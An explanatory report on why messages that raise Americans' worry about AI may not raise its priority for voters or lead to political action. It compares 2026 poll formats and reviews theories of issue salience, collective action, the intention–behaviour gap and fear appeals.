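# Worry about AI, its priority for voters, and political action: why messages that raise one may not raise the others

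## Concern, salience and action, and how each is measured

Many Americans worry about artificial intelligence (AI), but few voters consider it the country's biggest issue. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In June 2026, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. The cost of living got 29% and AI got 1%. The share of people who expect more harm than good depends somewhat on the poll's wording. Semafor reported that it was nearly four in ten in another 2026 poll, by Bentley University and Gallup, which is still far higher than the 1% who ranked AI first.

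Advocacy groups, companies and candidates all pay for messages about the dangers of AI. The easiest way to judge a message is to ask the audience afterwards how worried they are. But a campaign usually wants people to take some action, such as casting a vote or writing to a legislator, and that requires a different measurement.

### Six outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical question or test |
|---|---|---|
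| Concern | How worried a person says they are about AI or one of its risks, when the question stands alone | "How concerned are you about AI: very, somewhat, not much, not at all?" |
| Policy support | Agreement with a proposed measure when a pollster asks about it | "Do you favour or oppose a law that requires safety tests for powerful AI systems?" |
| Salience | How high an issue stands among everything a person wants politics to deal with | "What is the most important problem facing the country?" |
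| Vote weight | How much a candidate's position on an issue counts in a person's choice between candidates | A choice between two invented candidates who differ on AI and on other things |
| Intention | A stated willingness to act | "Would you sign a petition for stricter rules on AI?" |
| Recorded action | Something that researchers or organisers observed a person do | A count of completed signatures, sent letters or dollars given |

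Pollsters measure concern in several ways. Some ask whether a person feels more concerned than excited about AI, as Quinnipiac did in the March poll reported in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Others ask whether AI will do harm, or whether it is developing too fast. These questions are related, but a person can answer them differently. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because she worries about other people's jobs, yet expect little harm to herself.

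Policy support is easy to mistake for salience because pollsters often ask how "important" a policy is. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The question was already about AI, and respondents did not have to rank human control of AI against other concerns, such as the price of groceries. The result is therefore better evidence that people would support such a measure than that they consider it a priority.

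A poll question can also seem to measure vote weight when it measures only a preference about AI policy. Quinnipiac asked voters in the autumn whether they would prefer a candidate who wants stricter guardrails on AI, and nearly three-quarters said yes, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The candidates in that question differ only on AI. Real candidates also differ in party, record, and positions on issues such as abortion and taxes, so a voter who sincerely prefers guardrails may never face a race in which that preference decides their vote.

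A proper test includes the other considerations that affect a vote. In a candidate-choice experiment, researchers invent pairs of candidates, assign each candidate a party and positions at random, and ask respondents which one in each pair they would vote for. Suppose candidates who favour strict AI rules win 53% of their pairings and candidates who oppose them win 47%. Favouring strict rules rather than opposing them then raises a candidate's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Researchers can compare that effect with the effect of party or abortion in the same experiment, though the votes are still hypothetical.

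Intention and recorded action differ mainly in the effort they take. Telling an interviewer "yes, I would sign" takes a second and may please the interviewer, while signing a petition requires a name, an email address and sometimes another click in a confirmation message. Clicking on a petition link is also a real action, but a smaller one than signing, so clicks and signatures should be labeled separately.

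### Three ways of asking about salience

The oldest format is an open question, which people answer in their own words. Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and coders sort the answers into categories. Gallup's table for July 2026 has no category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which is marked with an asterisk, usually meaning a share that rounds to zero. Gallup's later figures for that category are no higher than 1%.

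An open-ended question shows which issues come to mind without prompting, which is close to what most people mean by a priority. Its weakness is that the answers have to be sorted into categories. One coder could put "AI taking our jobs" under technology and another could put it under unemployment, so the technology category may miss some people who had AI in mind. Counting them would move AI near the top only if there were a great many. Napolitan News Service (2026) uses an AI tool to sort the answers and also asks a separate question with a list of issues. Economic issues come first in both.

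A list question asks the respondent to pick one issue from a set. Echelon Insights' version begins "If you had to choose just one", shuffles its 16 options so that none benefits from being listed first, and then asks for a second choice. AI was the first choice of 1% of respondents and the first or second choice of 4%. List questions are quick, need no sorting of answers afterwards, and can be compared from month to month, but they measure only the issues they include. In CNN's exit poll of November 2026, as the conservative outlet The Blaze reported in *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), voters chose the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%). Those shares add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option, and the results don't show how many voters would have picked it.

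In the third format, respondents rate each issue separately. Gallup's standard wording is "How important will each of the following issues be to your vote for Congress", with four answers from extremely important to not that important. Pew Research Center (2026) had registered voters rate 16 issues this way before the midterm elections, and 44% called AI very important to their vote. These ratings are voters' own estimates of what matters to them, made without choosing between candidates or giving anything up, so they don't measure vote weight, even though the phrase "to your vote" suggests they do.

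So AI can stand at 44%, 1% or nearly zero in the same summer without any pollster having made a mistake. Much of the spread comes from the question formats. Pew's 16 "very important" percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter gave that answer to about eight issues and could add AI without dropping any of them. In Echelon Insights' first-choice question, the shares add up to 100%, so AI gains a voter only when another issue loses one. Gallup's open question lies in between. People may name more than one problem, but the July answers add up to 133%, so most people evidently stop at one.

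Ratings are still useful. An issue that rises from twelfth to fourth among a person's priorities has become more salient, but a question that allows only one answer will miss the change. One compromise is to ask for several answers. For *2026: The public's priorities and expectations* (2025), AP-NORC let people name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. For a message about AI, though, a higher rating is the weaker result, because a person can rate AI higher and leave the order of her other priorities unchanged.

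Health care shows the same split between worry and priority. Altman (2026), in *Are Health Care Costs THE Top Issue for Voters?*, compares two polls from the same year. The health-policy organisation KFF asked people how worried they were about affording various things, and health care costs came first. CNN asked people to name the biggest economic problem facing their family. The general cost of living came first, and food, gas and housing all finished well ahead of health care. Altman argues that people fear a large medical bill that may never come but pay for food every week. He adds that people rank issues differently depending on whether they are asked about their worries, their problems or what candidates should talk about.

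### How a message experiment works

Polls describe what people think at one moment. To learn whether a message changes what they think, researchers run a randomised experiment. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 2,000 survey participants to two groups. One group watches a two-minute video about the dangers of AI, and the other, the control group, watches something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, earlier worry and everything else, including traits the survey didn't measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the video.

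Say that 46% of the 1,000 people in the video group and 40% of the 1,000 in the control group call themselves very concerned (these numbers are invented). The treatment effect is the difference:

46% − 40% = 6 percentage points

With groups of this size the 95% margin of error is a little over 4 points, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. When people answer on a scale instead, researchers often divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If the averages on a scale from 0 to 10 are 6.4 and 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2.5, the effect is 0.4 / 2.5 = 0.16 standard deviations. This lets researchers compare results from a ten-point scale with results from a five-point one, but it doesn't let them convert a change in concern into a number of signatures.

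A treatment effect applies only to the outcome the researchers chose to measure. The video in this example has an effect on concern, but its effects on salience, votes and petition signing may each be large, zero or negative. Inferring one effect from another requires a further assumption, usually that people whom the video worried will behave like people who were already worried. This is a strong assumption, because someone who has worried about AI for three years probably differs in many ways from someone who started two minutes ago.

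Even if the assumption holds, a sizeable effect on concern can produce a very small effect on action. Imagine an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, where 3% of very concerned people sign a petition at the end of the survey and nobody else does. The control group has 400 very concerned people, so 12 sign. The video group has 460, so about 14 sign. The video has raised concern by 6 percentage points but signing by only about 0.2. An experiment of this size could not detect that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 50,000 people in each group. A small study that finds no effect on a rare action is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

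A study that measures only concern can also mistake a successful message for a failure. For example, a message that gives people who already worry a petition link and a deadline may collect many signatures without changing the average level of concern. Researchers call getting people to act "mobilisation" and reserve "persuasion" for changing what they think.

Timing also complicates measurement, mostly of salience. Pollsters ask about the most important problem early, before the survey has brought up any particular topic. It is the second question in Echelon Insights' survey and the fifth in Gallup's, just before the questions on the economy. Experimenters have to ask it after the message, when respondents have just watched two minutes about AI, so some will name AI only because they just heard about it. A second interview a few weeks later can distinguish this effect from a lasting change,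 but it makes the study longer, and some respondents drop out before it.

### One respondent, six measurements

Maria, an invented respondent, manages a dental office in Ohio and is in the video group. Before the video, she would have called herself somewhat concerned about AI. Afterwards, she sincerely answers "very concerned". She also favours a law that would require safety tests, but she would have favoured it before the video too.

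The respondent is then asked to name the most important problem facing the country. Her rent went up in May, and she writes "cost of living". If asked to rate each issue, she would have marked AI and nine others as very important. When shown two candidates, she picks the one from her own party, who opposes new rules on AI, over an opponent who supports them. She noticed the difference, but health care mattered more to her.

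A survey respondent says she would sign a petition for stricter AI rules. The next page links to a real petition. She opens it, sees that it requires her postal address, and closes the tab.

Maria's concern about AI rose, but its salience and its weight in her vote did not change. She already supported the policy before the video. She did not follow through on her intention to act, unless the researchers count the click as action. She answered every question honestly, yet a report on the video could call it a success or a failure depending on which of her answers it included.

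People also don't necessarily go through all six outcomes, or go through them in order. Maria's neighbour might sign a petition against a data centre at the end of his road because a friend brought it to the door, even if he has no particular opinion about AI. Someone else might rank AI first among the country's problems but never write to anybody about it.

### What depends on the difference

A campaign group's choice of measure determines which messages it funds. If the group tests two videos and keeps the one that produces more worry, it may discard the one that would have produced more letters, and it will not know because it did not count letters.

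Altman thinks that candidates do better by appealing to worries than to problems, because worries reach more people. This may be a reason to campaign on AI even though its salience is low. But his example is health care costs, which voters also see in their own bills, and it is unclear whether the advice applies to a risk that most people have not experienced. A candidate who wants to try it needs to know how much weight voters give AI when they vote, which a poll on concern does not measure.

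Legislators' offices already seem to go by salience. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93% of them, and AI and data centres by 6%. The staff were guessing about voters and may be wrong, but an office that sees its electorate this way has little reason to fear losing votes over AI, even if many constituents tell pollsters they are worried.

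## Why more worry need not change priorities or behaviour

A message about the dangers of AI can worry people without changing their priorities or behaviour. They may care more about other issues, or see no difference between the candidates on AI. They may think that writing to a politician would change nothing, or expect other people to write. They may intend to write and forget, or find the subject so frightening that they avoid thinking about it. Political scientists and psychologists have a theory for each of these failures, but they developed almost all of these theories by studying other issues, and the theories differ on what a campaign would have to change.

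### Small publics for each issue

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people have no real opinion on many of the issues that politicians fight over. He saw the electorate as a collection of small "issue publics", each made up of the people with a real opinion on one issue. He drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. On the role of government and private business in housing and electricity, the answers fitted a model in which some people never changed their minds and the rest answered as if by flipping a coin. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate belonged to that issue's public. He also thought that only members of an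 issue public change their votes or write letters over the issue.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague question wording accounted for much of this instability in people's answers. Converse had a partial rebuttal, because people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions.

In *Government policy and citizen passion*, Krosnick (1990) reports that people who consider their opinion on an issue personally important think about it often, see presidential candidates as further apart on it, choose between them partly because of it, and seldom change their minds. Most Americans care this much about very few issues, and which issues these are depends on their interests, the groups they identify with and their values.

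On this account, a two-minute video can lead someone to say she is "very concerned" about AI without bringing her into the issue public for AI, because the video doesn't change her job, friends or values. Such a video should therefore raise concern across the whole audience, but raise salience mainly among people with a personal stake, such as a translator who has lost clients to AI.

In the 2008 presidential campaign, Americans who considered an issue important were rarely more likely to know where the candidates stood on it. This is evidence against the theory that people follow the issues they consider important. Robison, in *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?*, used a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the campaign. They rated the importance of various policies, mostly in January, and later placed Barack Obama and John McCain on ten policies.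 Robison checked whether people who rated a policy as important were more likely to place Obama to the left of McCain on it. Importance predicted a correct answer in only two of 38 tests, each on one issue at one time. People who came to rate an issue as more important during the campaign didn't learn more about it either.

Robison suspects that the rating question measures importance badly, since many people call an issue important because they think they should. He doesn't conclude that importance is irrelevant. His explanation is plausible, and would apply equally to the "very important" ratings that pollsters collect on AI.

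### Whether worry is limited

Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, warned that raising concern about global warming could lower concern about other risks. According to this hypothesis, which psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. If it holds for AI, a frightening message about AI will reduce worry about, say, terrorism, and the next crisis will reduce worry about AI.

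The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a new worry displaces old ones, because it suddenly gave almost everybody a new worry. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, Twitter and the news to track worry about and attention to several threats in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020. There was little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen, and they considered it a bigger threat than Covid. However, people had heard about climate change for decades. Worry about AI is newer and may be easier to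 displace.

The Covid results suggest that people can add a worry without dropping one, so concern about AI could grow for years while the cost of living remains voters' top concern. If worry were limited, a message that raised worry about AI would reduce other worries, and AI would rank higher among voters' concerns.

Attention does seem to be limited, and it is probably more closely related to salience than worry is. For example, experimenters have raised an issue's priority by giving people more news coverage of it. A message about AI may therefore raise AI's priority for a person only until her attention moves to another story, even if she remains just as worried.

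Weber also suggests that worry may be necessary but not sufficient for people to act against a risk. If so, a campaign that raises worry may not change behaviour until it also removes the other obstacles to action.

### How an issue enters a vote

Political scientists often describe a vote as a weighted sum. The voter compares her own position with the candidate's on each issue, and multiplies her agreement by the weight she gives the issue:

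candidate's score = sum over all issues of (issue weight × agreement)

She votes for the candidate with the higher score. Suppose that only the economy and AI matter to her, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and that agreement runs from 0 to 1. On the economy she agrees with candidate A at 0.8 and with candidate B at 0.2, so she prefers A by 0.6. On AI she agrees with A at 0.1 and with B at 0.9, so she prefers B by 0.8. A's lead is:

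0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.46

Now a message convinces her that B is completely right about AI and A completely wrong. The gap on AI grows from 0.8 to 1.0, the largest possible, and A still leads by 0.44. To change her vote at the original gaps, the message has to change the weights. If AI has weight w and the economy has the rest, the candidates tie when:

0.6 × (1 − w) = 0.8 × w, so w = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43

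AI's weight would have to more than quadruple before B won.

| What the message does | AI's weight | B's lead on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.8 | A leads by 0.46 |
| Widens the gap on AI | 0.1 | 1.0 | A leads by 0.44 |
| Doubles AI's weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | A leads by 0.32 |
| Raises AI's weight to half | 0.5 | 0.8 | B leads by 0.10 |
| Raises AI's weight to half, but the candidates agree on AI | 0.5 | 0 | A leads by 0.30 |

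If the candidates hold the same position on AI (see the last row), the weight voters give it doesn't favour any of them. A campaign that has made AI a priority for voters therefore still needs a candidate who disagrees with the others about it.

Small changes can still matter in a close decision. If the voter preferred A on the economy by only 0.1, A would start 0.01 ahead, and widening the gap on AI to 1.0 would put B 0.01 ahead. Messages that affect only agreement should therefore change the votes of nearly undecided people and few others.

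It isn't clear how to find the weight voters give each issue. The obvious method is to ask people how important each issue is to them. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tried this with new importance questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980, and found no sign that voters gave more weight to the issues they called important. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, came to the same conclusion. Their evidence includes seven American election surveys from 1980 to 2008, according to Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024). Krosnick's results suggest that voters do give more weight to those issues. *Still Not Important Enough*, a study of Covid and the 2020 presidential election, describes the overall evidence as "mixed at best".

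The failures could mean that voters give issues similar weights whatever they say, or that they weight issues differently but can't report how. The second explanation is consistent with the model, but under either one, a message that raises AI's importance rating may not change its weight in how people vote.

Some voters also adopt the positions of a candidate they already like. A message may persuade a supporter of candidate A that AI needs rules, but on learning that A opposes them, the supporter may decide that they aren't needed after all and so agree with A again.

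### What one person can change

Voting is cheap compared with most other political action. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave what became the standard formula for whether voting is worth the trouble:

R = pB − C + D

Here p is the chance that one person's vote decides the result, B is what she gains if her side wins, and C is the time and effort voting takes. D is the satisfaction she gets from voting itself, such as feeling that she has done her duty. She votes if R is above zero. The same reasoning works for a letter or a petition if p stands for the chance that her contribution decides the outcome.

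Suppose a woman is considering writing to Congress to support an AI safety law. To use invented numbers, she values the law at $10,000, the time the letter would take at $5, and the satisfaction of writing it at $3.50. A message then convinces her that the danger is twice as great as she had thought.

| Letter | p | B | pB | R = pB − C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Congress | 1 in 10 million | $10,000 | $0.001 | −$1.499 |
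| To Congress, stakes doubled | 1 in 10 million | $20,000 | $0.002 | −$1.498 |
| To a town council | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 | −$0.50 |
| To a town council, stakes doubled | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2 | +$0.50 |

Doubling the stakes makes writing to Congress worth only a tenth of a cent more to her. The stakes would have to reach $15 million before she wrote. A form that saved her $2 worth of time would be enough to make her write, and so would a friend who made writing feel $2 more worthwhile. She writes to the town council because p, the chance that her letter changes the outcome, is a thousand times larger there. So a message about how terrible AI could be should do little for national campaigns and more for local ones, such as a fight over a data centre.

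Critics have long complained that D can explain any act after the fact, because anyone who votes can be said to have felt a duty to. Another objection matters more for AI. The example counts only the woman's own gain, but people also vote and write for the good of others, as Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007. Suppose the law is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million other Americans, and she values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of her own. B is then about $300 million and pB about $30, far more than she needs to justify writing. Warnings about human extinction appeal to this concern for others. But she would have had good reason to write before the message doubled anything, so anyone using the formula has to explain why she hadn't. She may never have thought the law had a chance.

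### Free riders and groups

The economist Mancur Olson described a different obstacle in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A safety law protects everybody, including people who did nothing to get it passed, so each person does best if others do the work. Suppose a law would be worth $500 to each of a million people, and a campaign to pass it would cost $20 million. If everyone gave $20, each would be $480 better off. But one person's $20 pays for only a millionth of the campaign, and a millionth of her $500 benefit is a twentieth of a cent. Making the law twice as valuable raises that to a tenth of a cent.

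Olson concluded that large groups need "selective incentives", benefits that only contributors receive. A union can offer its members legal help, and a local group can offer company and the approval of neighbours. His theory predicts that worry about AI will produce little action unless an organisation provides such incentives.

People contribute more than Olson's theory predicts. In laboratory games where each player can keep money or put it into a shared fund, players typically start by contributing around half of their money, although contributions fall as they repeat the game. People also sign petitions and donate anonymously. Free riding seems to reduce collective action without ending it, and the theory does little to explain who takes part.

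In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears proposed a model in which people join collective action when they are angry about unfair treatment, believe their group can change it, and identify with the group. In the model, identifying with the group also strengthens the anger and the belief. For example, a member of a writers' union is more likely than an outsider to be angry when a company trains AI on writers' books without permission, and to believe that writers can stop it. The psychologists combined 182 effects from earlier research and found that anger, belief in the group's efficacy, and identity each had a medium-sized relationship with collective action. Identification with an organised movement was more strongly related to collective action than membership of a social category.

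That list does not include worry. A message that presents AI as a danger to humanity may frighten people without giving them anybody to be angry at, a group to belong to or a reason to think the group could win. The model predicts that such a message will raise concern but lead to little action. A message about a named company that broke a promise to its users might add little concern but lead to more action.

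Much of the research behind the model is correlational, and many studies measured willingness to act rather than action. Taking action can also change the feelings and beliefs that the model treats as causes of action. Someone who goes to a protest because a friend asked her may come home angrier and more hopeful, with a new idea of who she is.

### From intention to action

A message may overcome all this and a viewer may decide to write, but many people who make such a decision never carry it out. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap.

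Correlations can't measure how much behaviour changes when intentions change. People who intend to exercise do exercise more, but many of them already did. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, the treatment significantly strengthened intentions, and the researchers then checked what people did. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

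Even the 0.36 may overstate how much the change in intentions affected behaviour. The same review included 15 experiments in which the treatment barely affected intentions, raising them by 0.07, yet behaviour rose by 0.20, according to Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025). The two sets of experiments surely differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the treatments changed behaviour partly in some way other than by changing intentions, perhaps by making people more confident that they could act.

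Later reviews found gaps of different sizes between changes in intentions and changes in behaviour. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. All these reviews included only experiments in which intentions had clearly changed. Some of those changes were probably overestimated by chance, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

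Attitudes and behaviour can change together. Conner and Norman also describe a review of 87 treatments that had changed people's attitudes, in which attitudes rose by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38. But psychologists in this field usually measure attitudes towards an act, such as whether avoiding red meat is good or bad. The equivalent for AI would be to ask whether signing a petition is a good thing to do. Concern about AI is an attitude towards a danger, and someone can be very worried about AI and still think petitions are useless.

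Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, explain that most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without having meant to. They forget, miss a deadline, skip a necessary first step or find something else to do. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended task after a five-second delay, and 24% did when they had to divide their attention. The request for a postal address that stopped Maria, the invented respondent, was a small obstacle of this kind.

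People are most likely to act on intentions that stay the same over time. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with less stable ones. An intention formed two minutes ago, at the end of a video, is too new for anyone to know whether it is stable.

Most of this evidence concerns exercise, diet and other health habits. Forgetting should matter less for a petition at the end of a survey, which people sign only once and can sign immediately using the link on the screen, but it should matter more for a letter that they have to write at home.

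### Fear without anything to do about it

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that frightening messages can produce two responses. A person first judges how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If the threat frightens her, she considers whether anything would work against it and whether she could do it. If she believes both, which Witte calls high efficacy, she tries to control the danger. Otherwise she tries to control her fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulative.

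Warnings about AI seem to invite the second response because, unlike a smoker who can give up cigarettes, nobody can protect herself from a dangerous AI system by her own efforts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about messages on human extinction. It argues that people defend themselves against reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, and that the danger resembles nothing in their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI.

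The claim about death draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world. In a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found little or no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. If most people were denying the danger, that share should be lower. The article treats the low number of internet searches for "AI extinction" as further evidence of the problem, but people may just not be interested.

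Witte's own theory has better support, but only in part. In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen reviewed the research and found that strong threats with strong efficacy messages changed behaviour most, while strong threats with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensiveness. In a stricter review in 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. They found that threat worked only when efficacy was high, but very few experiments met their criteria. The largest review, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, covered 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a positive average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour taken together. The effect was larger when the message said what to do, and the reviewers found no conditions in which frightening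 messages backfired.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that adding a workable step helps a frightening message than that the message will backfire without one. Nearly all of this evidence comes from dangers that individuals can do something about, so messages about AI may work less well than it suggests.

### Predictions that tell the explanations apart

If a message raised concern but not petition signing, that result would fit nearly all these theories. To choose between them, researchers have to vary something else along with the message.

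| Explanation | What researchers could vary or compare | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Issue publics | People with and without a personal stake in AI | Concern rises in both groups, salience mainly among those with a stake |
| Limited attention | Interviews before and after a large, unrelated news story | AI's salience falls, while concern holds |
| Vote weight | Close and lopsided choices between candidates | A message that affects only agreement changes votes only in close choices |
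| Small influence | A letter to a town council or to Congress | Raising the stakes produces more extra letters to the council |
| Free riding | Whether people hear that the petition already has enough signatures | Fewer people sign after hearing it |
| Anger, efficacy and identity | The same news about signatures | More people sign, above all those who identify with the movement |
| Intention–behaviour gap | A reminder or an easier form | More people who meant to sign do so, with no change in concern |
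| Threat and efficacy | A frightening message with or without a workable step | The step increases action most when the threat is strong |

The signature test is especially useful because Olson's theory and the collective-action model predict opposite results, but the number of signatures has to be well above what the petition needs. If it is just short, one more signature may matter, and even a calculating free rider has a reason to sign.

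Reminders can separate people who forgot from people who never meant to act. Someone who said yes to please the interviewer will probably ignore a reminder the next day, while someone who lost the link may welcome one.

If worry leads to action, the people whom a message worries should be the ones who sign a petition. But Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that with petitions on other causes, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it.

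## What opinion polls show about worry and priority

Most pollsters measure either worry about AI or its priority for voters. The American magazine The Argument measured both in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

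Worry and support for policy are high when pollsters ask about AI on its own. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, which reports on a survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 69% of British adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of US voters in a poll for the Rainey Center, a think tank, said it was essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. By contrast, computers and technology got 1% in October 2026 in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of answers to an open question.

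The table starts with questions about AI alone and ends with questions in which AI competes with every other problem.

| Format | Poll | When and whom | What people were asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry or belief, AI alone | Quinnipiac | March 2026, Americans | Whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 55% more harm |
| | *What the UK public thinks about AI* | December 2025, 2,911 UK adults | Whether they are concerned or excited about the future of AI | 69% concerned |
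| | The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Policy, AI alone | *What the UK public thinks about AI* | As above | Whether AI needs stronger laws or voluntary industry guidelines | 85% stronger laws |
| | Harbath | American voters | How important it is that 2028 candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection | 81% essential or important |
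| Rating many issues | Pew Research Center | Before the 2026 midterms, registered voters | How important each of 16 issues is to their vote for Congress | 44% very important, 11th of 16 |
| Choosing two issues | The Argument | As above | Their two top issues | 6% |
| Choosing one issue | Echelon Insights | June 2026, voters | The biggest issue facing the country, from a list of 16 | 1% |
| Up to five problems, in their own words | AP-NORC | 4–8 December 2025, 1,146 adults | "which problems would you like the government to be working on" in 2026 | Not among the ten most common answers, the last of which got 13% |
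| Most important problem, in their own words | Gallup | October 2026, adults | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | 1% for computers and technology |

Besides format, the polls differ in date, country and sample, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 81% to 1%. The figures for other issues fall in the same way when the format changes.

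### How other issues fare in the same formats

When Pew asked registered voters to rate issues, 59% said immigration was very important to their vote. But only 7% named immigration when Pew asked voters to say in their own words what they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss (Financial Express, *US midterms 2026*, 2026). For the economy, the figures were 84% and 29%. Pew asked the open question between 6 and 12 July (Butler, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*, 2026). Government ethics came second in that question with 9%, so at most 9% of voters named AI.

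The difference is even larger for the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026. In October, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the war was extremely important to their vote, and another 30% said it was very important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. In Gallup's open question the same month, 4% named a war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem.

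Politicians treated the war as more important than the 4% figure suggests. Malley (2026), in *Voters More Worried About Iran War Than Immigration Or Crime*, describes Republican nominees in close races in Michigan, Maine and Iowa who called for a quick end to it. Malley also reports an AP-NORC poll of 8–12 October that used a third question format. When registered voters were asked how important the war was, 62% called it one of the most important issues, and 31% called it important but not one of the most important.

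So AI's 1% in Gallup's open question isn't enough to show that politicians can ignore it. But AI is also low when people rate issues, while the war was near the top in every rating. The war was low only in the open question, partly because some people who had it in mind probably answered "fuel prices".

A rating of 44% is also lower than it sounds, because a sizable share of voters call even the lowest-ranked issues important. In Pew's ratings of 16 issues, the share of voters who called an issue very important ran from 23%, for policies on gay, lesbian or transgender people, to 84%. AI's 44% is in the lower half of that range. In Gallup's October ratings of 11 issues, 29% of voters called climate change, the lowest-ranked issue, extremely important.

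Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI as very important, but much of that gap may reflect a general difference in how the two groups used the scale. In Pew's ratings, AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported a Democratic candidate and 34% of those who supported a Republican, a gap of 20 points. Democratic supporters also gave higher ratings to most issues. Averaged over all 16, 59% of Democratic supporters and 46% of Republican supporters answered "very important", a gap of 13 points. AI ranked 9th among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican supporters. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

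### Results that seem to put AI near the top

The Rainey Center's 81% doesn't contradict the 1%, because the centre asked about AI alone. Its question also combined protecting jobs with regulation, so voters who cared about only one of them could agree. Most voters would probably also want candidates to have a clear plan for schools or roads, and without comparable figures for those issues, we can't tell whether 81% is unusually high. The poll is still good evidence that voters would welcome a plan for AI.

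The same centre also asked people about their three biggest concerns, and 57% included the price of food, gasoline or utilities, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. AI was a low priority even though it ranked above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. Relative to the length of the list, that is about as low as AI's place in Pew's ratings, where it ranked 11th out of 16.

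Pew's figures for the same issues are also close together. Abortion was very important to 46% of registered voters, gun policy to 45%, AI to 44% and climate and the environment to 41%. A change in question wording or ordinary sampling error could therefore put AI above or below abortion and guns.

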